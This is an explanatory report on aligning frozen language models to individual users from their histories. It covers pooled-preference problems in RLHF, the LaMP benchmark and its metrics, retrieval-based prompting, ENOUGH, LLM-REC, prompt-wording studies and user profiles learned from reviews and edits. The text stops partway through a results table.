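# Aligning language models to individual users from their history, without human annotation or fine-tuning

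## What does it mean to align a model to one user from history alone?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. What it writes depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers set during training. Alignment makes the model's answers fit what people want, and it usually produces one model that answers everyone in the same manner. Personalized alignment aims to fit the answers to what one particular person wants. Some methods attempt this using only the user history, meaning the posts, ratings, tags, edits or past chats that the person has left. These methods don't need anyone to label data, and they run on a frozen model, one whose weights don't change.

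### How ordinary alignment pools people

The standard way to align a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes in three stages. Developers first train the model on good example answers. The model then writes pairs of answers to many prompts, human labellers mark the better answer in each pair, and developers use those choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. Finally, they train the language model to earn high scores without drifting too far from its starting point. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classes the labellers as data workers, whose judgments are treated as "human preferences" in general. Somebody else, such as a project manager or a client, often decides which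 values those judgments should favor.

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big)$$

Here *r* is the reward score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. The formula has no term for the person choosing, so it gives the same probability for everyone.

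That omission matters as soon as two people disagree. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of users who disagree about how detailed an answer should be. In the simplest case there are two users who label the same number of pairs. Ana always prefers the concise answer and Ben always prefers the detailed one, so each style wins half the time in the pooled data. The reward model can fit that 50 percent rate only by scoring the two styles equally, which gives the last stage of training no reason to favor either. The model goes on writing concise and detailed answers in the same proportion as before. If that proportion was even, Ana and Ben each get the wrong style half the time, and more labels from the same two people will not help. In their experiments, Poddar and colleagues found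 that models trained on a pooled reward could fail by the standards of every group whose preferences were pooled.

Training on pooled comparisons can also favor a compromise that few people want. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0, and the third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Medium summaries have the lowest average value, 1 against 4/3 for the others, yet training on the pooled comparisons favors them because a comparison records which summary a reader chose and hardly reflects how much more the reader valued it. Between medium and short, the first and third readers each choose medium about 73 percent of the time, while the second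 chooses short about 95 percent of the time. Overall, medium is chosen over short 50.3 percent of the time.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved the general rule behind such results. Standard preference learning from anonymous comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats an alternative. This ranking can badly hurt a minority with a lot at stake. In the paper's example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on user feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the poorer students a lot.

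Gârbacea (2026) concludes in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that pooled training serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60 percent of annotators like direct answers and 40 percent like careful caveats, the model becomes direct for everyone. The argument is strongest for manner, length and detail. Shirali and colleagues point out that a single policy may be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety should outrank individual taste, and Gârbacea would also keep universal safety constraints.

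### Prompts, hidden states and weights

A developer can fit a model to Ana by changing its input text, its activations, or its weights.

The prompt is the text the model receives, which includes the user's query and anything the system adds to it, such as instructions or old records. Each layer of the model represents this text as vectors of numbers, called hidden states, and passes them to the next layer. Steering means changing hidden states while the model answers, to push the output in a chosen direction. It doesn't change the model's weights, and its effect ends when the developer turns it off.

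Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights or adds new trained ones. In supervised fine-tuning the developer supplies inputs together with the desired answers, and training makes those answers more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, works instead from preference pairs: two answers to one query, one of them marked as better. It skips the separate reward model and minimizes this quantity, averaged over all pairs:

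$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(\text{better}) - g(\text{worse})\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log p_{\text{new}}(y) - \log p_{\text{old}}(y)$$

Here *p_new(y)* is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y* to the query, *p_old(y)* is the probability that a copy from before training gives it, and *g(y)* is the answer's gain in log probability. The factor β controls how closely the model must stay to that copy. The quantity shrinks as the better answer becomes more probable than it was before training and the worse answer becomes less probable. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order count for more in each update. The formula doesn't require pairs from many people, so pairs from Ana alone would fit the model to Ana, if somebody could get enough of them.

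Retraining a full model for each person is expensive, so developers often train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen base model. One base model can then serve many people, each with their own adapter. The usual kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) tests this approach on the 100 people with the longest histories in the data.

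### Three questions to ask of any method

Who supplies the labels? Do weights change? What must the system add for each new query? The answers sort most methods into four families.

| Family | Who supplies the labels | Do weights change? | What each query needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| History in the prompt | The user, through past records | No | Selected records, as extra text |
| Written insights | The user, through past records that the model then describes | No | The description, as extra text, sometimes with records beside it |
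| Steering | The user's records, often by way of preference pairs that the model writes | No | A change to hidden states at chosen layers |
| Tuning | The user's records, human labellers or another model | Yes, or training adds new ones | The user's adapter, or nothing if the tuned model serves everyone |

A long history may not fit in the prompt, and a longer prompt takes more computing to process. Systems therefore use retrieval augmentation, which adds only the records most relevant to the query. Methods in the insight family compress the history further. The model reads the history and writes a short description of the person, such as "tags films by mood and rarely by genre". This self-generated insight goes into the prompt in place of the raw records or next to them. A stored description like this is called a user profile.

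The main example of steering is CHAMELEON, which Zhang, Adila and colleagues (2025) presented in *Personalize Your LLM*. It uses self-generated insights and edits to the model's hidden states. They compared it with methods including ALOE, which personalizes by supervised fine-tuning. Other tuning methods need less data from each user because they share data across users. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a group of them that places every user in a common low-dimensional space, estimates a new user's position from a few stated preferences, and then specializes a shared model with a small embedding or adapter. These methods still need the user to state some preferences, which a history may not contain.

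The families in the table overlap. CHAMELEON belongs to two, since its steering starts from written insights. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides methods more coarsely, into those that act during training and those that act when the model answers, and it puts learned per-user steering vectors in the training group. That is defensible, because someone has to compute the vector even if the model's own weights never change.

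### What "without human annotation" leaves in

Zhang and colleagues present CHAMELEON as personalization without access to human annotations. This means that nobody is asked to compare or grade answers for a model to learn from, but the user's own judgments are still used. A film fan who tags a movie "dark comedy" or a shopper who gives a kettle two stars has labelled an example in the machine-learning sense, though nobody hired them to do it. *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark on which much of this work relies, defines a user's past data as inputs paired with outputs "produced by or approved by the user".

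Users can do a lot of this unpaid labelling. In one version of LaMP, the average movie-tagging history holds about 159 tagged films. The average product-rating history holds about 188 reviews, because Salemi and colleagues left out shoppers with fewer than 100. A method may use only a few of these records, but they still contain human labels, so "without human annotation" mainly means that the developer doesn't pay for annotation.

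Histories also differ in what they reveal. A star rating is an explicit opinion. A tweet has no label and shows only how its author writes, while a past chat shows what somebody asked but often not whether the answer was any good. Human work has usually also gone into training the frozen model. CHAMELEON uses instruction-tuned models, and Rafailov and colleagues describe instruction tuning as training on instructions paired with human-written completions.

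### Predicting, imitating and satisfying a user

"Personalized" can mean that a model predicts what a user would do, writes the way they write, or answers them the way they would like. These are different skills. Someone who types in hurried lowercase fragments may want replies in full, careful sentences, so a model that copied their style would annoy them. A model could also predict all of a shopper's star ratings and still explain a tax form to that shopper at the wrong level.

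Xie and colleagues distinguish modelling a user from aligning with the user's preferences, and they criticize earlier surveys for blurring the two. They express the goal of alignment using a reward *r(x, y, u)*, which measures how well answer *y* to query *x* satisfies user *u*. A prediction or imitation test instead measures whether *y* matches what *u* actually produced.

Predicting a user's behavior can amount to serving their preferences. Xie and colleagues note that in recommendation and review prediction, behavior correlates strongly with preference, and better predictions of what people choose lead directly to better suggestions. A chatbot that remembers personal facts may please its user without any model of preferences. Sometimes it is more useful to imitate someone other than the user. A student gains much more from a model that imitates a good teacher than from one that imitates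 the student.

Some benchmarks test user satisfaction. *PersonalLLM*, for example, pairs open-ended prompts with many high-quality answers on which users would plausibly disagree, and the task is to give the answer that is best for a given user. Its users are simulated with existing reward models. Judgments from real people cost more to collect, and most tests of history-only methods measure prediction or imitation, which is cheaper.

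### The LaMP benchmark

LaMP, short for Language Model Personalization, is the most important of those tests for this report. It has seven tasks, three of which Zhang and colleagues used for CHAMELEON. Researchers still use LaMP. *Less Is Personal* (2026) reports results on six of the tasks with a frozen Qwen3.5-9B, a model released long after LaMP. The records below are invented but follow LaMP's format.

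| Task | A record from the user's history | New input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMP-2, movie tagging | "A man relives one day until he changes": thought-provoking | "An android asks a court to declare her a person" | thought-provoking |
| LaMP-3, product rating | "Does the job, no complaints": 3 | "Works fine, arrived on time" | 3 |
| LaMP-7, tweet paraphrasing | "ugh monday. coffee machine died, obviously" | "My bus is delayed once more, and I am tired of this rain" | "ugh my bus is late again, so over this rain" |

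In LaMP-2 the model must choose one of 15 tags for a film. Some name a genre (action, comedy, dark comedy, fantasy, romance, sci-fi), others a theme or feature of the story (dystopia, psychology, violence, social commentary, twist ending), and the rest describe the film's source or the viewer's opinion of it (true story, based on a book, classic, thought-provoking). Several would suit the android film, but the correct one is whichever this user picked on the film site MovieLens, so the task tests whether the model can predict the user's tagging habits. Random guessing would be right about 7 percent of the time.

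LaMP-3 is also a prediction task, in which the model reads an Amazon review and predicts the reviewer's rating, from 1 to 5 stars. Much of this can be predicted from the review alone, since angry reviews tend to come with one star whoever writes them. History helps with people like the shopper in the table, who gives a 3 to a product that "works fine" where another customer would give a 5. Salemi and colleagues acknowledge that the task is somewhat artificial, because real reviews usually include the rating.

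LaMP-7 tests whether a model can imitate a user's voice. To build it, Salemi and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase real tweets, which removed the user's voice. The model is given a paraphrase and has to reproduce the original tweet.

LaMP comes in two versions. One splits the data by user, so no one in the test set appears in the training set, though each test user still has a history. The other splits the data by time and tests the model on each person's most recent records, given the older ones.

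Each task has its own measures. Accuracy, for LaMP-2, is the share of films that get the right tag. It can flatter a model that answers "comedy" every time if comedies are common, so LaMP also reports F1. For a single tag, precision is the share of the model's uses of the tag that were right, recall is the share of the films with that tag that the model found, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

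An average over the tags gives the final figure. The model that always answers "comedy" scores zero on the other fourteen.

The main measure for LaMP-3 is mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance in stars between the predicted and the true rating. Three predictions that miss by 0, 1 and 2 stars have an MAE of 1. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count for more. For the same three predictions it is about 1.29. A model can do fairly well on LaMP-3 without any information about the user. In Salemi and colleagues' tests, FlanT5-XXL was off by 0.344 stars on average with no history and no extra training.

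LaMP-7 uses ROUGE, which measures the words a text shares with the target. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Both can combine precision and recall, as F1 does. ROUGE is the weakest of the measures because it can reward shared words over a similar voice. For the bus tweet, a model that returns ChatGPT's paraphrase unchanged shares five words with the original ("my", "bus", "is", "this", "rain") and scores 0.43 on ROUGE-1. A model that writes "argh no bus AGAIN, hate this weather" captures the voice far better, but shares only three words and scores 0.35. FlanT5-XXL reached 0.453 on the real tweets with no information about who wrote them. Salemi and colleagues acknowledge that standard measures for generated text leave the user out of the evaluation and may not suit personalized writing.

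## What can prompting with a user's history do, and where does LLM-REC fit?

The simplest way to adapt a frozen model to one user is to copy some of that user's records into the prompt before the question. The records show how the user tagged, rated or wrote in similar cases, and the model can continue the pattern. A new record is usable as soon as the user creates it.

### From history to prompt

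Salemi and colleagues published the standard recipe together with LaMP:

$$\text{prompt} = \phi_p\big(x,\; R(\phi_q(x),\, P_u,\, k)\big)$$

Here *x* is the new input and *P_u* is the history of user *u*. The function φ_q turns the input into a search query, which in LaMP is the input itself. The retriever *R* returns the *k* records that best match the query. The function φ_p joins those records, the task instruction and the input into one prompt.

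Suppose that Ana has tagged 159 films and the system must predict her tag for a new one.

1. The system writes each of Ana's records as text with fixed fields, such as the film's description and her tag.
2. The retriever scores all 159 records against the new film's description and keeps the top few, here three.
3. The system puts those three records in front of the question.
4. The frozen model processes the whole prompt and generates a tag.

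The finished prompt might look like this. The records and wording are invented, but the tags are LaMP's own.

```
Here are films that one user has tagged.

Film: A robot gardener keeps working after its owners die.
Tag: thought-provoking

Film: A lawyer defends a man whom the whole town wants to hang.
Tag: social commentary

Film: A man relives one day until he changes.
Tag: thought-provoking

Which tag would this user give the next film? Reply with one tag only.

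Tags: action, based on a book, classic, comedy, dark comedy, dystopia,
fantasy, psychology, romance, sci-fi, social commentary,
thought-provoking, true story, twist ending, violence

Film: An android asks a court to declare her a person.
Tag:
```

Without the records, "sci-fi" would be the natural answer, but Ana tagged a film about a robot "thought-provoking", so that is a better guess.

The retriever determines which records reach the model. BM25 ranks records by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words. Contriever is a neural network that turns texts into vectors and ranks records by how close their vectors are to the query's, so it can match "android" with "robot". A system can also take the newest records. Salemi and colleagues found that none of the three was clearly best.

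### What the records add

Salemi and colleagues tested the method on two frozen models, FlanT5-XXL and GPT-3.5. The results below are for the version of LaMP that splits the data by user.

| Task | Measure | FlanT5-XXL, without → with history | GPT-3.5, without → with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which of two papers a researcher will cite | Accuracy | 0.520 → 0.699 | 0.541 → 0.695 |
| Movie tagging | Accuracy | 0.365 → 0.414 | 0.408 → 0.508 |
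| Product rating | MAE (lower is better) | 0.344 → 0.267 | 0.706 → 0.620 |
| Writing a news headline | ROUGE-1 | 0.163 → 0.182 | 0.136 → 0.150 |
| Writing a research paper's title | ROUGE-1 | 0.442 → 0.450 | 0.387 → 0.390 |
| Writing an email's subject line | ROUGE-1 | 0.362 → 0.482 | no result |
| Tweet paraphrasing | ROUGE-1 | 0.453 → 0.448 | 0.399 → 0.390 |

History helped most with citations. Without the researcher's earlier papers, neither model did much better than random guessing, which would be right half the time. The exception was tweets, where both models scored slightly worse with history. This may be because the paraphrase already shares many words with the original tweet, and seeing the user's other tweets leads the model to replace them.

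Another possible reason is that a few separate tweets give a poor picture of someone's overall style. *Improving RAG for Personalization with Author Features and Contrastive Examples* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2025) tried adding a summary of that style to the prompt. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) A frozen Gemma-2 27B given up to 50 of the user's past tweets scored 0.437 on ROUGE-1. The score rose to 0.501, a relative gain of 15 percent, when the prompt also included the user's ten most frequent words and ten most frequent grammatical patterns, computed from the whole history, and sample tweets by very different authors for contrast. The best combinations added less for headlines (0.214 to 0.228) and paper titles (0.475 to 0.483). Numerical features such as average sentiment helped less than words did, and some lowered the scores. Yazan and colleagues noticed that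 models given a sentiment score tended to exaggerate it.

More records do not always help. *Less Is Personal* compares prompts with different numbers of records, using Contriever and a frozen Qwen3.5-9B. A quality index across six LaMP tasks rose from 96.15 with no history to 98.71 with five records, then fell to 97.93 with ten. Even with five records, 23.2 percent of answers were worse than the same model's answers without history, as were 31.7 percent with ten.

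### When a record is only an example

A record from a user's history can improve an answer without revealing anything about the user. Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, and a past email with its subject line shows how to write subject lines no matter who wrote it. A higher score after adding history is therefore weak evidence that the model has adapted to the user.

One of Salemi and colleagues' experiments shows how large this effect can be. They fine-tuned a small model, FlanT5-base, to write email subject lines, and it scored 0.379 on ROUGE-1 with no records. Adding a single random email from anyone in the dataset raised the score to 0.473, and a random email from the user's own history raised it only slightly more, to 0.486. The score reached 0.586 when BM25 picked the user's most relevant email, but these figures don't show how much of that gain comes from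 personalization, because an earlier email on the same subject might have nearly the same subject line whoever wrote it.

The results for movie tagging were different. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 0.468 with no records, 0.442 with a random record from any user, and 0.497 with a random record from the same user. Other people's tags were misleading, as you would expect if people use tags differently.

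### Swapping in someone else's record

Random records from other users are a crude comparison because they are usually about something else. *Less Is Personal* uses a stricter test that splits each record into a context, such as a film description, and the user's action, such as a tag. For each record, the researchers looked for three records by other users with a similar context, relevance to the query, length and, where available, date. They didn't match on the action because that is where users differ. For example, Ana's robot film, tagged "thought-provoking", might be swapped for a similar film that Ben tagged "sci-fi".

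Let ℓ(S) be the log probability, averaged over the words and word pieces (tokens) of the correct answer, that the frozen model gives that answer when the prompt contains the records *S*. The test compares what record *r* adds with what each replacement *j* adds in its place:

$$\Delta_{\text{own}} = \ell(S) - \ell(S \text{ without } r), \qquad \Delta_j = \ell(S \text{ with } j \text{ for } r) - \ell(S \text{ without } r)$$

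The user-specific gain of the record is

$$\rho_r = \max(0, \Delta_{\text{own}}) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \max(0, \Delta_j)$$

Suppose Ana's record adds 0.05 and the three replacements add 0.03, 0.02 and −0.01. Negative values count as zero, so the replacements average about 0.017 and the user-specific gain is about 0.033. Without this rule, a stranger's record that made the results worse would increase the user-specific gain.

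For a whole set of *t* records, the measure is the average over the records:

$$p(S) = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{t}\sum_r \rho_r & \text{if } \ell(S) > \ell(\text{no records}) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The condition matters because a set of records can lower the probability of the correct answer, but by less than the strangers' records would.

The researchers also swapped records in cruder ways and measured the effect on the answers. The table's quality index is set to 100 for the user's own records.

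| Records in the prompt | Quality index | Gain in log probability per token over no records |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 100.0 | +0.041 |
| Matched records from other users | 99.1 | +0.024 |
| Records with contexts and actions mismatched | 98.7 | +0.018 |
| Random records from other users | 98.5 | +0.012 |
| Another person's whole set | 98.0 | +0.005 |

About 59 percent of the gain in log probability remained with matched records from strangers, so only about 41 percent depended on the records being the user's own.

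That split is approximate. The researchers could find suitable matches for only 87.5 percent of the records, and the rest may include the most unusual ones, which would make the personal share look too small. But they chose the user's records with a method that favors user-specific ones, so ordinary retrieval may do worse. The test also measures how distinctive a record is, not how well it describes the user. If Ana and Ben both tag slapstick films "comedy", Ben's record helps as much as Ana's, so the test counts a real habit of Ana's as generic.

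### ENOUGH trains the selector

*Less Is Personal* introduces ENOUGH, the method that chose those records. Contriever first retrieves up to 20 candidates. A small network, the controller, then adds one record at a time and can stop at any point, even before adding any. When it stops or reaches ten records, the frozen model generates one answer.

The generator is frozen, but the controller is trained. During training, the researchers tried many sets of records for each example and scored each set by how much it helped:

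$$\text{score} = \text{gain over no records} + 0.4 \times \text{user-specific gain} - 0.1 \times \text{prompt cost}$$

ENOUGH rescales the two gains so that tasks are comparable, and the cost depends on the number of tokens added. Computing the gains requires the correct answers, which LaMP supplies for its training examples. The controller learns to predict the results, so it doesn't need the answers in use. ENOUGH avoids fine-tuning the language model but still requires training a second model on data from many users. The earlier *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) also trains the selection step. One of its methods learns from the quality of the generated answers whether to retrieve at all and which retriever to use.

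ENOUGH beat eight other retrieval methods on all six tasks. With Qwen3.5-9B, its movie-tagging accuracy was 53.9 percent. The best competing method reached 52.1 percent, and using the top five Contriever records gave 49.8 percent. The average error on product ratings was 0.269 stars, compared with 0.314 for Contriever. ENOUGH used an average of 510 tokens of history, compared with 931 for Contriever. For users with short histories, it added no records in 26.6 percent of cases.

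The controller still makes mistakes. When the researchers added a record that was relevant to the query but showed conflicting behavior, the share of answers that the user's history made worse rose from about 13 to 19 percent.

### LLM-REC enriches the items

*LLM-Rec* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) also uses prompts for personalization, but for recommender systems, which rank items such as films or recipes for each user. Its premise is that item descriptions leave out things people care about. A recipe may be suitable for vegans without containing the word "vegan", so a recommender that relies on the description can't identify it as vegan.

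LLM-REC has a language model write extra text about each item. Most of its prompts begin "The description of an item is as follows", followed by the description. The prompts fall into four families, and the table gives the wording that distinguishes each.

| Family | Wording |
|---|---|
| Basic | "paraphrase it"; "summarize it with tags"; "what kind of emotions can it evoke?" |
| Recommendation-driven | "what else should I say if I want to recommend it to others?"; "what tags should I use if I want to recommend it to others?"; a request to recommend the item by stressing the feelings it might stir |
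| Engagement-guided | "Summarize the commonalities among the following descriptions", then the item's description and those of three related items |
| Combined | The first recommendation-driven question, then "This content is considered to hold some similar attractive characteristics as the following descriptions" and the related items |

Lyu and colleagues chose the related items based on user behavior. They built a network linking each user to the items that user had interacted with, then used personalized PageRank to find the three items where a random walk starting from the target item would most often end. For example, two films count as related if many of the same people watched both. Because the method pools everyone's behavior, the enriched text is the same for every user.

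In one example, a film's description is about a child psychologist and a boy who can communicate with the dead. GPT-3's paraphrase only restated this. With the recommendation-driven prompt, GPT-3 called the film a suspenseful and thought-provoking psychological thriller. Given the same prompt for a macaroni and cheese recipe, it added that the dish was flavorful, creamy and easy to make.

A separate recommender then uses the text:

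1. A frozen text encoder, Sentence-BERT, turns the original description and each piece of new text into vectors, which the system joins end to end.
2. A small neural network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes the item's vectors.
3. A table holds a learned vector for each user ID.
4. The dot product of the user's vector and the item's vector determines the predicted chance that the user will interact with the item.

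Lyu and colleagues trained the recommender on past interactions, with random items that the user had not touched as negative examples. For user *u* and item *i*, *y* is 1 if they interacted and 0 if not, and ŷ is the predicted chance. Training minimizes

$$L = -\sum_{(u,i)} \big[\, y_{u,i}\log \hat{y}_{u,i} + (1-y_{u,i})\log(1-\hat{y}_{u,i}) \,\big]$$

The user's tastes are stored in the vector for that user's ID. The language model never receives an individual's history and makes no recommendations.

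### LLM-REC's results

Lyu and colleagues tested LLM-REC on two datasets: MovieLens-1M, with about a million film ratings from 6,040 people, and Recipe, with about 132,000 interactions from 2,589 users of Food.com. On MovieLens they ignored the number of stars and predicted only whether someone had rated a film, so that experiment measures what people watch and rate, which only partly reflects what they like.

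The main measure is NDCG@10, which rewards a system for putting the right items near the top of its list:

$$\text{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\text{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{NDCG@10} = \frac{\text{DCG@10}}{\text{best possible DCG@10}}$$

Here rel_i is 1 if the item in place *i* is correct and 0 otherwise. If there is one correct item, ranking it first scores 1, second 0.63, third 0.5, and anywhere below tenth 0.

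| Text given to the recommender | MovieLens-1M | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Original description only | 0.3640 | 0.0580 |
| With all the text from Llama-2 7B | 0.3867 (+6.24%) | 0.0632 (+8.97%) |
| With all the text from GPT-3 | 0.3951 (+8.54%) | 0.0706 (+21.72%) |

The percentages are relative to the plain recommender, which scored very low on Recipe, so the 21.72 percent gain there is a rise of only 0.0126. With Llama-2's text, LLM-REC scored lower than AutoInt, a more complex recommender that reached 0.0658 on Recipe using only the original descriptions.

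No single family of prompts accounts for the whole gain. On MovieLens, the basic prompts raised NDCG@10 by 2.94 percent, and the other three families raised it by 4.01 to 4.45 percent each. On Recipe, the recommendation-driven prompts gave the largest gain, 11.90 percent, but the basic prompts were close behind at 11.03 percent. Repeating the original vector to make the input longer lowered the MovieLens score to 0.3567, so the size of the input doesn't explain the gain.

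Only a small part of the generated text may be useful. Adding genre words to GPT-3's paraphrase gave 0.3822 on MovieLens, better than the 0.3777 from its full recommendation-driven paragraph. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the longer text also contains distracting material.

### The baseline named LLM-REC is something else

Zhang and colleagues call LLM-REC the closest work to CHAMELEON and use a baseline of that name in their experiments. They describe it as personalizing language models with "summaries of selected top user history data", which doesn't match the method Lyu and colleagues published.

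| | LLM-REC as published | The baseline as Zhang and colleagues describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Text the language model works on | Descriptions of items | Selected records from the user's history |
| Where information about the user goes | Into a trained vector for the user's ID | Into the prompt, as a summary |
| What produces the final output | A small trained recommender | The language model |
| Task | Ranking items | Tagging films, rating products and paraphrasing tweets |

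The published LLM-REC method couldn't run on these LaMP tasks without major changes, because its recommender ranks items and can't write a tweet. The baseline must therefore be an adaptation, and it is closer to methods that put a written user profile in the prompt. Lyu and colleagues discuss adding a user's recent items to the prompts, but only as a possible extension.

The difference also matters for Zhang and colleagues' decision to leave LLM-REC out of their test on unseen users. Their reason was that prompt-based methods treat seen and unseen users alike. This is true of their baseline, but the original 2023 recommender needs a trained vector for each user and has none for a new user. CHAMELEON's lead over the baseline is evidence of how it compares with prompting from summarized history, but not of how it compares with the original recommender.

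### Does the wording of the prompt matter?

A language model can also make recommendations directly from a prompt that contains one user's history and a list of candidates. In *Revisiting Prompt Engineering*, Kusano, Akimoto and Takeoka (2025) compared 23 types of such prompts across 12 language models and eight datasets, covering areas including films, books, groceries, news and recipes. From each dataset they drew 100 light users, with 6 to 11 interactions, and 100 heavy users, with at least 31, or 1,600 users in total.

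The model had to rank ten items. One was the user's most recent choice, and the other nine were mostly random items the user had not chosen. The main measure was nDCG@3, which works like NDCG@10 but counts only the top three places. A random ranking would score about 0.21. The plain prompt gave the user's history and the ten items and asked for a ranking.

Three alternatives did better than the plain prompt across the five cheaper models, after statistical adjustment for differences between users, models and measures. With each alternative, the model first wrote a longer response, then gave its final ranking in reply to a second message.

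- Rephrase asked the model to restate and expand the question.
- Step-Back asked it to "consider the principles and theories behind this question".
- ReAct had it work through labelled steps of observation, thought and action.

With GPT-4.1 mini, the score rose from 0.458 with the plain prompt to 0.481 with Rephrase, 0.476 with Step-Back and 0.487 with ReAct. The benefit varied by model. ReAct lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 0.432 to 0.369, and in 21.5 percent of cases that model ranked three items or fewer instead of the required ten.

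Several popular techniques didn't help, including telling the model to think step by step or that the result mattered for the user's career. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to pretend to be the user lowered its score to 0.408. CHAMELEON's movie-tagging prompts also begin by asking the model to suppose it is the user, although that task is different. Having the model describe the user before ranking helped two of the five cheaper models significantly and hurt one.

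Kusano and colleagues then tried the three successful prompts on stronger models, using a smaller group of 160 users. Each cell gives nDCG@3 and the cost of the run.

| Model | Plain | Rephrase | Step-Back | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465, $0.78 | 0.548, $1.74 | 0.543, $1.69 | 0.533, $1.78 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.475, $0.43 | 0.550, $1.15 | 0.516, $1.08 | 0.547, $1.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.526, $2.13 | 0.515, $4.89 | 0.527, $4.87 | 0.561, $5.76 |
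| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.621, $3.85 | 0.621, $9.23 | 0.628, $8.71 | 0.609, $10.69 |

The stronger models mostly didn't need special wording. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well with the plain prompt as with any other, at less than half the cost. GPT-4.1 scored higher with ReAct, but the difference was not statistically significant. Extra reasoning could hurt, as Claude's score fell from 0.621 to 0.555 when Kusano and colleagues turned on its thinking mode. These models are now old. If the pattern holds, current ones should gain even less from elaborate wording, and which records are chosen will matter more than how the prompt is phrased.

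## Can a model write useful insights about a user from their history?

Retrieval copies a few old records into the prompt and leaves the model to work out what they have in common. Insight methods have a model work this out beforehand and write down the result, which the system can reuse for many queries and the user can read and correct.

### From five reviews to one insight

The full procedure has five steps, although many methods leave out the third.

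1. Select records, such as the newest ones or those closest to the task.
2. Ask the model what traits or preferences they reveal.
3. Check each proposed insight against further records.
4. Store the insights that pass as a user profile.
5. Add the profile to the prompt when the user asks something new.

Suppose that Ana has left these five reviews, which are invented.

| Product | Stars | Review |
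|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 2 | "Boils fast, but the beep wakes the whole flat" |
| Blender | 2 | "Great smoothies. Sounds like a drill" |
| Toaster | 4 | "Slow and plain, never makes a noise" |
| Desk fan | 5 | "Weak breeze, but I can sleep next to it" |
| Keyboard | 5 | "Nobody on my calls hears me typing" |

These ratings could mean that Ana cares more about quiet than performance, or that she is harder to please with kitchen equipment. In two further reviews, she gave a silent slow cooker 5 stars and a fast but rattling printer 2. The system therefore drops the kitchen insight and stores "prefers quiet products, even if they are slower or less powerful".

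Later, Ana asks which of two vacuum cleaners to buy. Without the profile, the model recommends the one with stronger suction, but with the profile, it recommends the quieter one and explains that its suction is slightly weaker.

Retrieval could have missed this, because none of her reviews is about a vacuum cleaner and a search for similar products would not specifically favor the reviews that mention noise. With only five records, the system could include them all, but real histories are often much longer.

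### Short profiles, and whose profile it is

The simplest design does not check the insights the model writes. *STEP-BACK PROFILING* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to condense each user's history into a short "gist" of their traits and interests. The prompt then contained this profile and the five records a retriever found most relevant.

Tang and colleagues compared the method with LaMP's published results for GPT-3.5 using only retrieved records. Accuracy at sorting news articles rose from 0.693 to 0.729, and the average error on product ratings fell from 0.658 to 0.274 stars, but accuracy on citations fell from 0.701 to 0.624. They didn't rerun the baseline with their own prompt, so different wording may explain part of the improvement on ratings.

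They also tested whether the profile had to describe the right person. In a second benchmark, the model wrote parts of scientific papers using profiles of the papers' authors. For titles, ROUGE-1 was 0.475 with retrieved records alone, 0.505 with the authors' profiles added and 0.498 with the profiles of random other users. Across the four writing tasks, random profiles produced 71 to 82 percent of the gain from the authors' profiles, so most of the benefit didn't depend on whose profile it was, as with strangers' records.

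### Learning from edits

People often correct a model's draft before they use it, and the correction shows what they disliked and what they wanted instead. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRELUDE, a framework based on these corrections. Its method, CIPHER, uses a frozen GPT-4.

1. It finds the earlier documents most similar to the new one and looks up the preference it inferred for each.
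2. GPT-4 merges those preferences into one description and writes a draft that follows it.
3. The user edits the draft.
4. If the edits are substantial, GPT-4 writes a new preference that would explain them. Otherwise CIPHER keeps the description it used.
5. It stores the preference with the document's vector for later use.

In most tests, a second GPT-4 simulated the user, with a different hidden preference for each kind of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and playful storytelling for news. The measure was the total edit distance over 200 documents, meaning the smallest number of tokens the user would have to insert, delete or replace.

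| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
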